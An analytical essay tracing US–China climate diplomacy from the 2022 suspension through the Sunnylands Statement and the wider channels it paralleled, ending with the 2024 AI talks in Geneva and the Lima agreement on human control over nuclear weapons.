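The most definite loss was the launch of the climate working group. China Dialogue's *Roundtable* (2022), a set of expert comments now on the Dialogue Earth site, reports that China halted plans to set up the group and called off the September meetings on methane, forestry, clean energy and action by cities. Climate Home News also listed the circular economy (reusing materials) as a topic. Woodroofe told Climate Home News that the group was valuable because it would bring together technical specialists to discuss practical problems, such as how to cut methane further or get more people into electric cars. Xie told Hou that the two countries were about to put their 2021 joint statements into practice when Pelosi's visit interrupted them.

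It was unclear which levels of cooperation the suspension covered. Alden Meyer, a longtime analyst of climate negotiations at the think tank E3G, said that it might apply only to Kerry and Xie or, worse, to research and cooperation at every level. Caroline Zhu, an analyst at S&P Global, thought that Chinese state-owned companies, research institutes and industry associations might also pause their American contacts. The ministry did not mention links between American states or cities and their Chinese counterparts, so these were formally unaffected. But the September session on cities would no longer take place, and local officials in China may well have hesitated to test whether such links were still allowed.

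Kerry and Xie gave different accounts of their private contact. At the New York Times event, during the suspension, Kerry said he had emailed Xie and received no reply: "He's not allowed to answer me, and it's very complicated." In November Xie said the two had communicated in eight emails while the talks were suspended, according to *US, China meet for climate talks as Xie says door is open*, a Bloomberg report that Air Freight News reprinted. He also told a press briefing that unofficial exchanges had never been interrupted (S&P Global (2022)).

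Both men could be partly right, because Xie may have started to answer after Kerry's complaint, or may have counted Kerry's own emails among the eight. But Xie also told Bloomberg that he had initiated the "resumption" of the private talks, which implies that they had stopped. Most likely, contact lapsed for some weeks and then resumed at a low level. Even eight emails in three months would be a steep drop for two teams that had once met dozens of times in a year. The envoys' 25-year friendship did not keep a working channel open once Xie's superiors had decided to suspend the talks, though it probably helped the two men start again. At COP27, the UN climate conference that opened in Egypt in early November, they met informally at least three times within a few days, as Bearak and Friedman (2022) reported in *After Months of Silence, Chinese and U.S. Climate Envoys Briefly Speak*.

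China stayed in the UN negotiations. When Wang Wenbin blamed Washington for the suspension, he also promised that China would take an active part in the UN talks and keep its targets of peaking carbon dioxide emissions before 2030 and reaching carbon neutrality before 2060. Xie said China had by then worked out implementation plans for energy, industry, buildings and transport.

The United States also kept acting on climate change. On 12 August, a week after the suspension, the House was due to give final approval to the Inflation Reduction Act, which put a very large amount of public money into clean energy, according to the *Archive* of Georgetown University's Earth Commons. Biden signed it the following week. The two governments then argued about it on Twitter, where China asked whether the United States could deliver on the law (AP's *China US Climate* (2022)). Meanwhile, China was burning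 coal at close to record rates because heatwaves and drought had strained its power supply. The US law and China's coal use both had little to do with whether Kerry and Xie were speaking.

### How much was lost

Many experts thought the damage would be modest. Deborah Seligsohn, a former US diplomat who studies Chinese politics and energy at Villanova University, argued in Borenstein and Larson's *On China, US and climate, action, not talk is key* that both countries cut emissions through domestic action, and not mainly because of international pressure. Nigel Purvis of the consultancy Climate Advisers thought passing the American climate law would matter more than the breakdown in talks, because China would have to respond to the law. Scott Moore of the University of Pennsylvania noted that the two countries had taken arguably their biggest domestic steps on climate while their rivalry worsened.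 Belinda Schäpe of E3G expected them to try to outdo each other in green technology and in aid to poorer countries, which could benefit everyone.

Others worried about work that neither country could easily do alone. Joanna Lewis of Georgetown University singled out the technical problems of reducing methane. Zhu of S&P Global expected trouble over emissions from international shipping and aviation, which involve more than one country. The same report raised concerns about the rules for trading emissions cuts across borders. Governments still had to agree on how to stop two countries from counting the same cut.

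China announced the suspension less than 100 days before COP27. John Podesta, a former White House official who had taken part in the unofficial 2020 meetings, told E&E News that negotiations would be "all that much more difficult" without serious dialogue between the two largest emitters. Bernice Lee of Chatham House feared that other governments, or business interests in the two countries, would use the quarrel as an excuse for delay.

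Li Shuo of Greenpeace East Asia called the suspension bad news but agreed that domestic action mattered most. He argued in China Dialogue's roundtable, however, that earlier exchanges with the United States had played a partial role in two of China's domestic decisions, the 2020 carbon neutrality target and the 2021 promise to stop building coal plants abroad. If Li is right, some domestic action depends partly on talks. The evidence is mixed. When China announced the neutrality target, the official channel had been inactive for years, though experts from both sides were meeting unofficially. American influence is more plausible for the coal promise, which came in the same month as Kerry's visit to Tianjin, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

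Competition can replace cooperation on some subjects but not others. A country that builds better batteries or solar panels can sell them, so rivalry gives it a reason to hurry. It has much less to gain from measuring the methane that leaks from an old coal mine, so the suspension probably did the most damage to work on methane. China had said it intended to produce a national methane plan before COP27, and Kerry was still speaking of an ambitious one in August. China published its plan in November 2023, a year late. No one has shown that the suspension caused the delay, and an agency drafting such a plan has many other reasons to be slow.

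The talks resumed before COP27 ended, sooner than the gloomier forecasts had assumed. By 19 November Xie was calling the renewed formal talks "very constructive", according to AFP's *China's climate envoy praises constructive US talks* (2022). The effect of three months without talks on either country's emissions would be very hard to detect, particularly because the working group had not yet done any work. The group did not begin operating until after the Sunnylands Statement of November 2023, more than a year behind schedule. The suspension and later quarrels between the two governments both contributed to that delay.

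## November 2022 to November 2023: from Bali to the Sunnylands Statement

### Bali reopens the formal talks

In October 2022 Kerry said that formal climate talks could resume only if Biden and Xi decided they should (Schonhardt, 2022, *Biden’s thaw with China could shape the climate talks*). The two presidents met on 14 November in Bali, Indonesia, just before a summit of the G20 group of large economies. It was their first meeting in person since Biden took office, 101 days after China announced the suspension of climate talks.

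The two governments published different accounts of what the presidents had agreed. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2022) said the presidents would "empower key senior officials" to keep talking about a list of shared problems that began with climate change. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Bali* (2022) contained a narrower promise to work together for the success of COP27, which was due to end four days later. S&P Global's *US, China agree to facilitate COP27 success, but differences remain* (2022) noted that China had not explicitly announced any official climate talks outside the conference.

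The broader American version soon looked right. On 16 November Kerry confirmed that he and Xie had resumed formal talks, according to National Observer's *Ministers push climate talks* (2022). Three days later Xie told reporters that the talks would continue after the conference, with some meetings in person, AFP reported. The two still disagreed about who should pay for climate damage in poorer countries. Kerry wanted China to help because it was the largest current emitter. Xie replied that the Paris Agreement gave that duty to developed countries, and that China was not one.

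China reopened the climate talks without winning any visible concession on Taiwan, the dispute that had led it to close them. According to Beijing, Xi repeated that Taiwan was a red line, and Biden said that the United States did not support its independence. According to Washington, Biden objected to China's "coercive and increasingly aggressive actions" towards the island. Beijing may have valued hearing Biden's assurance about independence in person, but Xi himself remarked that Biden had given it many times before.

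### The balloon and the refused call

The presidents had also agreed in Bali that Blinken would visit China. In early February 2023, shortly before the planned trip, a Chinese balloon drifted across the continental United States. The US government said it was spying on strategic sites, while the Chinese government said it was a civilian airship, used mainly for weather research, that had strayed off course. Blinken postponed the visit, and on 4 February an American fighter jet shot the balloon down over the Atlantic.

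Lloyd Austin, the US defence secretary, then asked for a secure call with his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe, but China declined (Ruwitch, *The Pentagon says China declined a phone call*, 2023). A Pentagon spokesman said that lines between the two militaries were "particularly important in moments like this". The Chinese defence ministry replied that by shooting down the balloon, Washington had failed to create "a proper atmosphere" for dialogue (Caixin, *Beijing Rejects U.S. Phone Call to Thrash Out Balloon Spat*, 2023).

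The climate talks slowed, though China did not announce a new suspension. Climate Home News' *Despite Taiwan and spy balloon tensions, China invites US for climate talks* attributed the lack of meaningful engagement to the balloon and Taiwan. It also cited Xie's health as a reason. Kerry said Xie had suffered "something of a stroke" in January and could not work for about a month and a half. With one of the two negotiators ill, the talks would probably have slowed that winter even without the balloon.

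In the second half of April, Xie invited Kerry to China during a video call. Biden authorised the trip, but Kerry told Ratz, Marsh and Volcovici that China first had to publish its overdue plan for cutting methane and make progress in moving away from coal (*U.S. climate envoy Kerry says China has invited him for talks*, 2023). Kerry also had to wait for other American officials to visit first. On 19 June, while Blinken was finally in Beijing, Kerry said he was "anxious" to speak to him to help work out when he could go himself (Reuters, *China-U.S. climate partnership vital despite differences, Kerry says*, 2023). Janet Yellen, the Treasury secretary, went next, and Kerry followed in July, although China had still not published the methane plan.

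### Kerry in Beijing

Kerry's visit from 16 to 19 July produced the first substantive climate discussion between the two governments since August 2022, according to a Guardian report cited in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 27 July 2023* (2023). The resumption in November 2022 had therefore been limited, since it allowed the envoys to negotiate but they negotiated little over the next eight months.

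The envoys spent about four hours together on 17 July, according to *Tackling climate crisis requires new definition of China-US cooperation, John Kerry says* (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). Kerry said that his goal had been to "unstick" the talks, according to *Assessing Special Envoy Kerry's Visit to China*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The visit ended without a joint statement, but the talks had some substance. *U.S.-China climate meeting outcome in Beijing, July 2023* (Hultman, Cui and Zhu, University of Maryland, 2023) reports agreement on areas for future work, including rapid cuts in emissions from electricity, a subject that reappeared in the November statement.

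Chinese leaders also used the visit to repeat that climate was tied to other issues. Wang Yi, by then the Communist Party's top foreign policy official, told Kerry that climate cooperation could not be separated from the wider relationship. He asked Washington to keep to the one-China principle and "properly handle the Taiwan issue", according to The Diplomat's *With Kerry in Beijing, China Signals It Will Go Its Own Way* (2023). Premier Li Qiang was gentler. He asked the two countries to respect each other's "core concerns", a phrase that for Beijing always includes Taiwan, but also proposed more "institutionalized cooperation" on climate, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Li Qiang Meets with U.S. Special Presidential Envoy for Climate John Kerry* (2023). CSIS thought this proposal might hint at the stalled working group.

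The Diplomat noted an irony in Wang's position, since China often asks India, in their border dispute, and Southeast Asian countries, in their maritime disputes, to set the quarrel aside so that it does not obstruct cooperation elsewhere. Beijing evidently does not object in principle to keeping a dispute separate from other subjects, but it does object when the dispute is over Taiwan.

Xi did not meet Kerry. While Kerry was in Beijing, Xi told a national conference on environmental protection that China would decide for itself how, and how fast, to reach its carbon goals. Kerry replied that the United States was not dictating anything to anybody. Xi's speech did not rule out a joint statement, but it made China unlikely to accept a new target that looked like an American demand.

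### Two Taiwan disputes that did not stop the talks

The first Taiwan dispute of 2023 came in the spring, when Taiwan's president, Tsai Ing-wen, stopped in the United States during a longer trip. In April she met Kevin McCarthy, Pelosi's successor as Speaker, in California. The meeting was an alternative to McCarthy visiting Taiwan immediately, according to CSIS's *Analyzing China’s Escalation after Taiwan President Tsai Ing-wen’s 2023 U.S. Transit*, and Washington played down Tsai's visit as a transit stop.

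China still responded with military exercises around Taiwan, held from 8 to 10 April under the name Joint Sword. Taiwan counted 91 Chinese military aircraft on the last day, compared with a one-day high of 66 during the August 2022 exercises, though this time China fired no missiles over the island. China also sanctioned the two American institutions that had hosted Tsai and did not answer a US request for a call between Biden and Xi. But it announced no major new diplomatic countermeasures against Washington.

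CSIS offered several possible reasons. China may have wanted to avoid another diplomatic backlash like the one in August 2022, or may have judged that a meeting in California deserved a smaller response than a visit to Taipei. It may also have had little left to suspend, since seven of the eight channels it had closed in 2022 were still shut.

That last reason doesn't apply to climate, the channel that had reopened, because Beijing could have closed it again. Instead, Xie invited Kerry to China within weeks of the Tsai–McCarthy meeting. But there was little to suspend, since Xie had not been back at work for long and the two sides had made no visible progress since COP27.

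The second dispute was a somewhat better test, because by August the envoys had met in Beijing and Washington hoped for results in the autumn. Vice-President Lai Ching-te, the favourite to succeed Tsai, passed through New York and San Francisco while travelling to and from a presidential inauguration in Paraguay. The Diplomat's *Despite China’s Threats, Taiwan VP’s US Visit Sees Muted Reaction* (2023), published before Lai returned, reported a muted reaction. On 19 August, the day after Lai got home, China launched air and naval drills around Taiwan as a "stern warning", according to Hong Kong Free Press' *China launches military drills around Taiwan as ‘stern warning’* (2023). Less than three months later, Xie was in California for more climate talks.

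These two cases show that a dispute over Taiwan does not automatically stop climate talks. They are weaker evidence that the talks had become safe from such disputes. Taiwan's leaders had stopped over in the United States before, as a Taiwanese spokesperson pointed out in Fortune's *Taiwan condemns China responding to vice president trip with military exercises* (2023). A Speaker's visit to Taipei was much rarer, and because McCarthy met Tsai in California, nobody found out in 2023 how China would respond to another one.

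### What the Sunnylands Statement contained

In October Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, made a climate-themed trip to China. *Analysis on U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement*, written for the Asia Society by Li Shuo, formerly of Greenpeace, counts the trip among the contacts that led up to the agreement. A governor cannot commit the federal government, but states run many climate policies of their own, and the two national governments later promised to support cooperation between American states and Chinese provinces.

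Kerry and Xie met again from 4 to 7 November at Sunnylands, a California estate where Obama and Xi had held talks in 2013. China had finally released its methane plan by the last day of the meeting. *U.S.-China Sunnylands Statement Shows Renewed U.S.-China Climate Commitment* (2023), from the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development (IGSD), an environmental group, lists a briefing on the plan dated 7 November. The two governments published their agreement, the *Sunnylands Statement on Enhancing Cooperation to Address the Climate Crisis* (Kerry and Xie, 2023), on 14 November, exactly a year after the Bali meeting and 466 days after the suspension.

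The table compares its main points with what the two governments had agreed in 2021.

| Subject | 2021 | November 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Working group | Intended to set one up | Decided to put it into operation, with the two envoys in charge |
| Methane | China intended to write a national plan | Both would carry out their national plans, start technical cooperation immediately and develop methane actions or targets for 2035 |
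| 2035 national climate targets | Intended to announce them in 2025 | Targets would cover the whole economy and all greenhouse gases |
| Renewable energy | Intended to cooperate on policy | Backed efforts to triple the world's capacity by 2030 and intended to speed up building at home |
| Coal | China would phase down consumption in 2026–2030 | Reaffirmed the 2021 agreements and added no new limit |

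These steps were useful, but they mostly restored arrangements that the two countries had once had or had already planned. The working group was the one that should have met in September 2022, with nearly the same topics and the same task of reviewing progress. The governments also agreed to "restart" a forum on energy efficiency and to "recommence" talks on energy policy.

The promise that 2035 targets would cover all greenhouse gases was new for China, whose national climate target had previously covered only carbon dioxide, according to Hultman, Cui and colleagues in *The new U.S.-China climate statement*. The change matters because China emits more methane than any other country. With a target for carbon dioxide alone, China could meet it even if its coal mines leaked twice as much methane. But neither government said how much it would cut, so the new targets could cover every gas and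 still be low. The two governments also prefaced the promise by reaffirming that each country sets its own target.

They were also more open than before about electricity. Both intended to build renewables fast enough to replace some coal, oil and gas generation, and to "anticipate" a "meaningful absolute" fall in the sector's emissions after they peaked. Li considered this notable because China had never openly discussed what would follow the peak in the 2020s. Li also noted that the two countries supported tripling the world's renewable capacity without promising to triple their own.

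The Chinese text of the statement leaves the date of the fall in electricity emissions more open than the English text does. The English sentence ends with "in this critical decade of the 2020s", so a reader naturally takes it to mean that emissions will fall before 2030. In the Chinese text, which Tsinghua University's *关于加强合作应对气候危机的阳光之乡声明* (2023) prints with the English, the same phrase opens the sentence, far from the words about emissions. A Chinese official could fairly argue that the decade applies to building renewables, and that emissions will fall after they peak, whenever that is.

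The only specific numerical target for the two countries was that each would aim to advance at least five large carbon capture projects by 2030. Carbon capture means trapping carbon dioxide at a factory or power plant and then using or burying it. David Waskow of the World Resources Institute, a research organisation in Washington, thought the technology would provide only "a sliver" of the emissions cuts the world needs, according to the institute's *STATEMENT* (2023).

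### What the two governments left out

Coal was the largest omission. Hultman and colleagues noted that China had more than 130 gigawatts of new coal power under construction and had issued more permits for new coal plants in 2022 than in any year since 2015. Kerry had warned in July that these plants would undo some of the benefit of China's wind and solar farms. But China neither agreed to stop approving new coal plants nor set a date for closing old ones. Waskow was disappointed that the two countries had not called for a rapid move away from fossil fuels in the 2020s. That criticism is slightly harsh, because they did intend to replace some fossil generation, but they didn't say how fast.

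Better relations might not have produced a promise on coal, because China had strong domestic reasons to keep its coal plants. CSIS argued in July that China's leaders were unlikely to speed up their climate targets while the economy was recovering slowly and they feared blackouts. Carbon Brief reported that drought had cut hydropower output by nearly 23% in the first half of 2023, while generation from coal and other fuels had risen by 7.5%. The United States had its own constraints and made no specific promise to use less gas.

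Li judged that neither side had made a groundbreaking domestic commitment, unlike in the Obama–Xi agreements. Hultman and colleagues saw "substantial new areas of commitment". The two assessments are compatible, because the new promises mostly concerned which gases and sectors the countries would address. Li's standard is more useful for judging the effect on emissions.

Kerry and Xie also did not promise to keep the working group going if relations broke down again. They did not mention Taiwan either, which is unsurprising in a climate agreement. Wang had told Kerry four months earlier that climate could not be separated from the rest of US–China relations, and the agreement did not commit either side to keeping them separate.

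### When the other channels came back

Biden and Xi met on 15 November in Woodside, California, the day after the statement came out. They welcomed the envoys' work and agreed to restore several other channels China had closed in 2022. They also agreed to hold government talks on AI. The table gives the date each channel returned. Most of the dates come from Shattuck's *The Legacy of the Nancy Pelosi Visit to Taiwan* (2026), and the start of the counternarcotics group comes from the White House's *Readout of the U.S.-PRC Bilateral Counternarcotics Working Group Inaugural Meeting* (2024).

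| Channel closed in August 2022 | Presidents' agreement | Actual return |
|---|---|---|
| Climate talks | November 2022 | Formal talks by 16 November 2022; decision to start the working group on 14 November 2023 |
| Defense Policy Coordination Talks | November 2023 | January 2024 |
| Counternarcotics cooperation | November 2023 | Working group launched on 30 January 2024 |
| Theater commanders' talk | November 2023 | September 2024 |
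| Military maritime meetings | November 2023 | After 2023; still continuing in the second Trump administration |
| Repatriation, legal assistance and transnational crime | None that Shattuck records | No date that Shattuck records |

Climate talks resumed about a year before any other channel whose resumption date is known. The theater commanders, the officers most likely to need each other in an accident at sea, did not speak until 25 months after the suspension and ten months after the presidents agreed to restore that contact.

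Isaac Kardon, a specialist on the Chinese military, argued in *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023) that Beijing has a pattern of withholding defence contacts to show displeasure, then offering to resume them as a "concession" in return for something else. Kardon also doubted that the Chinese military would answer the phone in a crisis. The refused call in February supports that doubt, although the channels were closed at the time and a restored one might work better.

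### Whether the summit or the climate revived the talks

The climate talks may have resumed because the presidents wanted better relations and a summit, or because climate change was too urgent to leave alone. The best evidence for deciding between these explanations comes from COP27. Kerry and Xie had already held informal talks in Egypt before the presidents met in Bali, and Kerry had said publicly, "I stand ready to negotiate," as Bearak and Friedman reported, but formal negotiations had not started. On 16 November, two days after Biden and Xi met, Kerry confirmed that formal negotiations had begun. The presidents' meeting was the change since the previous week, when climate change was just as urgent and the envoys were at the same conference.

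Most of the events of 2023 suggest that the climate talks depended on the wider US–China relationship. Kerry went to Beijing only after Blinken and Yellen had gone, and The Diplomat concluded that a general thaw had made his visit possible. He told Vice-President Han Zheng there that he hoped for real results at the Asia-Pacific economic summit in San Francisco that November, where Biden and Xi were expected to meet. Kate Logan of the Asia Society Policy Institute told Carbon Brief that joint climate action could serve China as a "strategic olive branch". The envoys finished their talks on 7 November, and the Sunnylands Statement appeared a week later, on the eve of the presidents' meeting.

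That last piece of timing is weaker evidence than it seems. COP28, the next UN climate conference, was due to open in Dubai on 30 November, so envoys who cared only about the climate would also have wanted an agreement by mid-November. The statement's longest paragraph, by far, is about what COP28 should decide. Officials also like to save good news for summits, which may make the presidents' role look more decisive than it was.

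The presidents' meetings also can't explain why climate came back first. Biden and Xi could also have restored the military and counternarcotics talks in Bali, but those didn't resume for another year. Climate had the advantage of a UN conference already under way and two envoys who were old friends. Climate was also a relatively easy subject for the two governments, according to Climate Home News. Li Shuo told the site that if the two countries couldn't discuss a subject where their interests overlapped, it was hard to see what they could discuss.

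There is less evidence that the urgency of climate change moved Beijing. On 16 July 2023, the day Kerry's visit began, a weather station in Xinjiang recorded 52.2°C, the highest temperature ever measured in China. The visit still produced no joint statement that week, and the droughts of those years had pushed China towards burning more coal. A dangerous climate gives a government good reasons to act at home, but it may still not want to negotiate with a rival. So the presidents probably decided when the talks resumed, and climate probably returned before other subjects partly because it was convenient to discuss. Neither government has published its internal discussions, which might show that climate mattered more to the decision than this evidence suggests.

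Another reason for the envoys to hurry was that they might soon leave their posts. By the spring of 2023 Kerry was talking about retiring, Xie was still recovering, and a Republican might win the White House the following year. "If not them now, then who?" asked Thom Woodroofe, the former climate diplomat. He thought the two men's standing at home gave their countries a rare chance to agree.

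## 2024 and 2025: the first AI talks and the end of the climate channel

### An agreement to talk about AI

Biden and Xi agreed at Woodside in November 2023 to hold talks on AI, which the Americans had been requesting for some time. Julian Gewirtz, formerly senior director for China on Biden's National Security Council, recalled in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* that Beijing's first response was "a cold shoulder". Chinese officials resented American export controls, which restrict sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Gewirtz thinks they eventually agreed because the rest of the world was looking to the two countries for leadership, and because China had little to lose by talking.

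The two governments described the agreement differently. Huang and colleagues noted that the US government spoke of addressing "the risks of advanced AI systems", while the Chinese government only listed AI among subjects for cooperation, alongside counternarcotics. Neither government gave details of the talks. Matt Sheehan, who wrote the AI part of that analysis, advised the US government to start by exchanging good practice and leave binding agreements for later, since each country would regulate its own AI companies anyway.

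### Geneva, May 2024

The two delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, which included the Commerce Department. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's North America department, led a delegation from six bodies, including the science ministry and the internet regulator.

The two governments issued no joint statement. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) said that the Americans had discussed how each country manages AI risk and had raised concerns about misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In the Chinese account, which the newsletter Geopolitechs translated, China said that the United Nations should lead in governing AI and protested against American restrictions on its AI industry. The Chinese account did not mention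 Taiwan.

The Americans had arrived with high hopes and left disappointed. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026) that the Chinese delegates dismissed worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told the paper that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". They had some reason to, since the United States was ahead in AI and was already withholding chips to slow China down. A request for caution could look like another attempt to do that.

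In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, Singer (2026) blames mismatched expectations. Singer says the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. The official lists suggest that this contrast is slightly oversimplified, because China also sent officials from four agencies that deal with technology or the economy, and diplomats and security officials led both sides. However, the lists name only agencies, so they don't show who did most of the talking. Singer also says that Washington rejected a "chips for safety" bargain in 2024, under which it would have eased the controls in return for Chinese safety measures.

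The first serious obstacle to the AI talks was therefore a dispute about AI itself. A week after the meeting, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, warned that the talks would have to survive both related and unrelated "derailers", and that nobody could fully separate AI from the wider relationship. Export controls were a related derailer, and Taiwan would be an unrelated one that the negotiators would find just as hard to do anything about.

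China's choice of delegation leader suggested that the second danger was real. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* notes that Beijing put its America department in charge, and infers that Beijing saw the talks partly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had seen earlier climate talks. If talks serve that purpose, stopping them is an obvious way for Beijing to show that relations are bad.

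### Lai's inauguration and the summer arms sales

Lai Ching-te became president of Taiwan six days after the Geneva meeting. On 23 May the Chinese military began two days of exercises around the island, calling them a punishment for "separatist acts". The table lists the main Taiwan events of 2024 and 2025 and what happened in each channel in the following weeks.

| Taiwan event | AI | Arms control and military | Climate |
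|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024: Lai takes office; China holds exercises | No meeting planned | Defence chiefs met on 31 May | Local officials met in California on 29–30 May |
| June 2024: US arms sales | In August, both sides agreed to a second round | China suspended arms control talks on 17 July | Working group met in Beijing in September |
| October 2024: Chinese exercise; US arms sales of about $2 billion | Presidents' statement on nuclear weapons, 16 November | China's defence minister refused a meeting in November | Joint summit on methane, 12 November |
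| December 2025: US arms package of about $11 billion; Chinese exercise | No talks under way | China announced no suspension | Channel already gone |

The inauguration does not seem to have closed any channel for US–China talks. Less than a week after the exercises ended, American and Chinese officials gathered in Berkeley, California, for an event on climate action by states, provinces and cities that the two countries had promised in the Sunnylands Statement. Lloyd Austin met China's new defence minister, Dong Jun, in Singapore that same week. Beijing directed its anger at Taipei, and the inauguration was not Washington's doing.

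American arms sales to Taiwan had more effect. In June 2024 the United States approved several, including about $360 million worth of armed drones. On 17 July Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian announced that China was suspending consultations with the United States on arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. Lin said that repeated arms sales to Taiwan had spoiled the political atmosphere for the talks and that Washington was entirely responsible. The State Department replied that China was following Russia in refusing to discuss arms control while the relationship had other problems.

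The two governments had held only one round of these consultations, in November 2023, and American officials had complained in the spring that China had not responded in substance to their proposals. China also had little to gain from the talks. It had about 500 nuclear warheads at the start of 2024, against 3,708 in the American stockpile, according to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists estimates quoted by RSIS, and its total was rising quickly. A government that is catching up has good reason to avoid questions about how large an arsenal it plans to build. Taiwan may therefore have been the cause of the suspension, or a respectable excuse for leaving talks that Beijing already disliked. Either way, China suspended talks that the United States wanted more than it did, as it had in August 2022.

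### What Beijing left open

China agreed to continue the AI talks and the climate working group, which it could also have suspended in July. Sullivan met Wang Yi near Beijing on 27 and 28 August, six weeks after the arms control announcement. *Wang Yi and U.S. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Hold Strategic Communication* (2024), the account by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Wang told Sullivan the United States should "stop arming Taiwan", and that the two sides agreed to keep cooperating on climate change and to hold a second round of AI talks "at an appropriate time".

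That phrase gave no date, and the White House's *Readout of National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan's Meeting* (2024) mentioned AI safety only among the subjects on which the two sides had discussed "progress and next steps". The ministry listed the AI round alongside a video call between the two countries' theater commanders. The commanders spoke in September, but the AI round never took place under Biden.

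Experts were still talking unofficially. CPIFA (2024), a Chinese institute for unofficial diplomacy, reported a video meeting on 7 August. The Americans included Craig Mundie, once Microsoft's head of research and strategy, and the former Treasury secretary Larry Summers. The Chinese side included Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington. People of that standing can pass ideas to their governments but can't make agreements for them.

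Of the three channels, the climate channel had the best year in 2024. Kerry and Xie both left their posts early in the year, so the working group lost the friendship that much of the earlier diplomacy had relied on. John Podesta, who had helped keep unofficial climate talks going in 2020, replaced Kerry, and Liu Zhenmin, a former vice foreign minister, replaced Xie. They met in Washington on 8 and 9 May to discuss the energy transition and greenhouse gases, and again in Beijing in early September. In November, at the COP29 conference in Azerbaijan, the two governments and the host country held a summit on methane and other gases besides carbon dioxide.

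Wang and Bland, writing between the September meeting and the US election, took these visits as evidence that a formal structure helps officials keep meeting despite political tension. The group also kept working after both envoys were replaced, which supports their view. But US–China relations were fairly calm in 2024, and no American of Pelosi's rank went to Taipei. The group's members exchanged a good deal of information about policy and technology, but they produced no new joint target, and no one has traced any cut in emissions to their work.

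### Human control over nuclear weapons

China held another large exercise around Taiwan on 14 October, four days after Lai's national day speech. Later that month the United States approved the sale to Taiwan of air defence systems worth up to $1.16 billion and radars worth up to $828 million. Biden and Xi nonetheless met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November, eleven days after Donald Trump won the US presidential election, and reached their only agreement on AI during Biden's presidency.

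In one sentence, the presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The wording is almost the same in the White House account and in China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), but the surrounding text differs. By the American account, the presidents also affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese account leaves out both points and says only that they wanted more international cooperation and "AI for good for all".

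The sentence rules out a machine that launches a nuclear weapon on its own, but it still allows a system that analyses satellite data, reports an incoming attack and leaves a president ten minutes to decide whether to believe it. A human would still control that decision, but would base it mostly on what the AI reported. Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic and says the two countries need to work through these steps one at a time. The two countries also did not agree on a way to check that the other was keeping its word.

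Sullivan made only modest claims for the agreement in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). He said he saw no imminent risk that anyone would hand nuclear weapons to AI. He was more worried about two nuclear powers with advanced AI being unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field. The United States gave up nothing, because its nuclear policy had required a human "in the loop" since 2022. China seems to have changed its position more. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had declined to sign a similar text at a summit in Seoul that autumn, and the Lowy Institute cited earlier reports that Washington had been pressing a reluctant Beijing. Sullivan would not explain the change.

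*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a May 2026 article in the newsletter AI Safety in China, says that the Geneva meeting "produced" this agreement. That probably gives the meeting too much credit, since the Americans who were there remember it as a failure. Six months of further contact, including Sullivan's talks with Wang, separated the meeting from the agreement, and an outgoing president usually wants something to announce. In July the United States also co-sponsored a Chinese resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly, as China had done for an American one in March, so diplomacy on AI had not stalled as much as the lack of a second round suggests.

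The agreement does not fit a simple account of how Beijing uses Taiwan. Since July, China had refused to discuss nuclear weapons in the talks set up for that purpose, citing arms sales to Taiwan. Yet it agreed to a principle about nuclear weapons three weeks after a much larger sale. In Lima, Xi named Taiwan as one of four red lines that Washington must not challenge, but he did not make the nuclear principle conditional on a concession.

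### The refused meeting

Days later China withheld contact again, when Dong declined Austin's offer to meet at a gathering of defence ministers in Laos. Robertson (2024) reports in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks* that, according to a senior American defence official, China cited arms sales to Taiwan. The official doubted that this was the real reason, noting that Beijing had previously blamed sanctions, the balloon and Pelosi's visit.

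The doubt is fair, though a government can be sincerely angry about several things in turn. Beijing also lost very little by Dong's decision. Austin had two months left in office, the defence minister's post in China is largely ceremonial, and American officials admitted to Robertson that such meetings achieve little in themselves. It was unclear at the time whether a wider break would follow. Biden had said in Lima that military leaders were talking regularly at several levels, and both presidents had spoken well of those contacts.

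In both of its 2024 refusals, China responded to arms sales by withholding talks about arms, but it did not withhold talks on AI or climate. This response was narrower than in August 2022, when China also cut contact on drugs, crime and climate. The difference may come from the provocation, since American arms sales are frequent and a Speaker's visit is rare. Or China may have valued the calmer relations that Xi and Biden had restored at Woodside, and chosen refusals that would not disturb them.

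### Why no second AI round followed

The second round of AI talks failed to happen in two stages, and Taiwan is not a convincing explanation for either.

Between May 2024 and January 2025 the Biden administration wanted to continue the talks, but China was in less of a hurry. Sullivan believes that Xi and Wang Yi accepted the need for talks and authorised them, but regarded them as "a longer-term process". They had also seen that Washington would not discuss the export controls on the terms they wanted. From early November they knew that any Biden official they met would soon leave office. Eight months is not a long delay in diplomacy, and these reasons seem enough to explain it.

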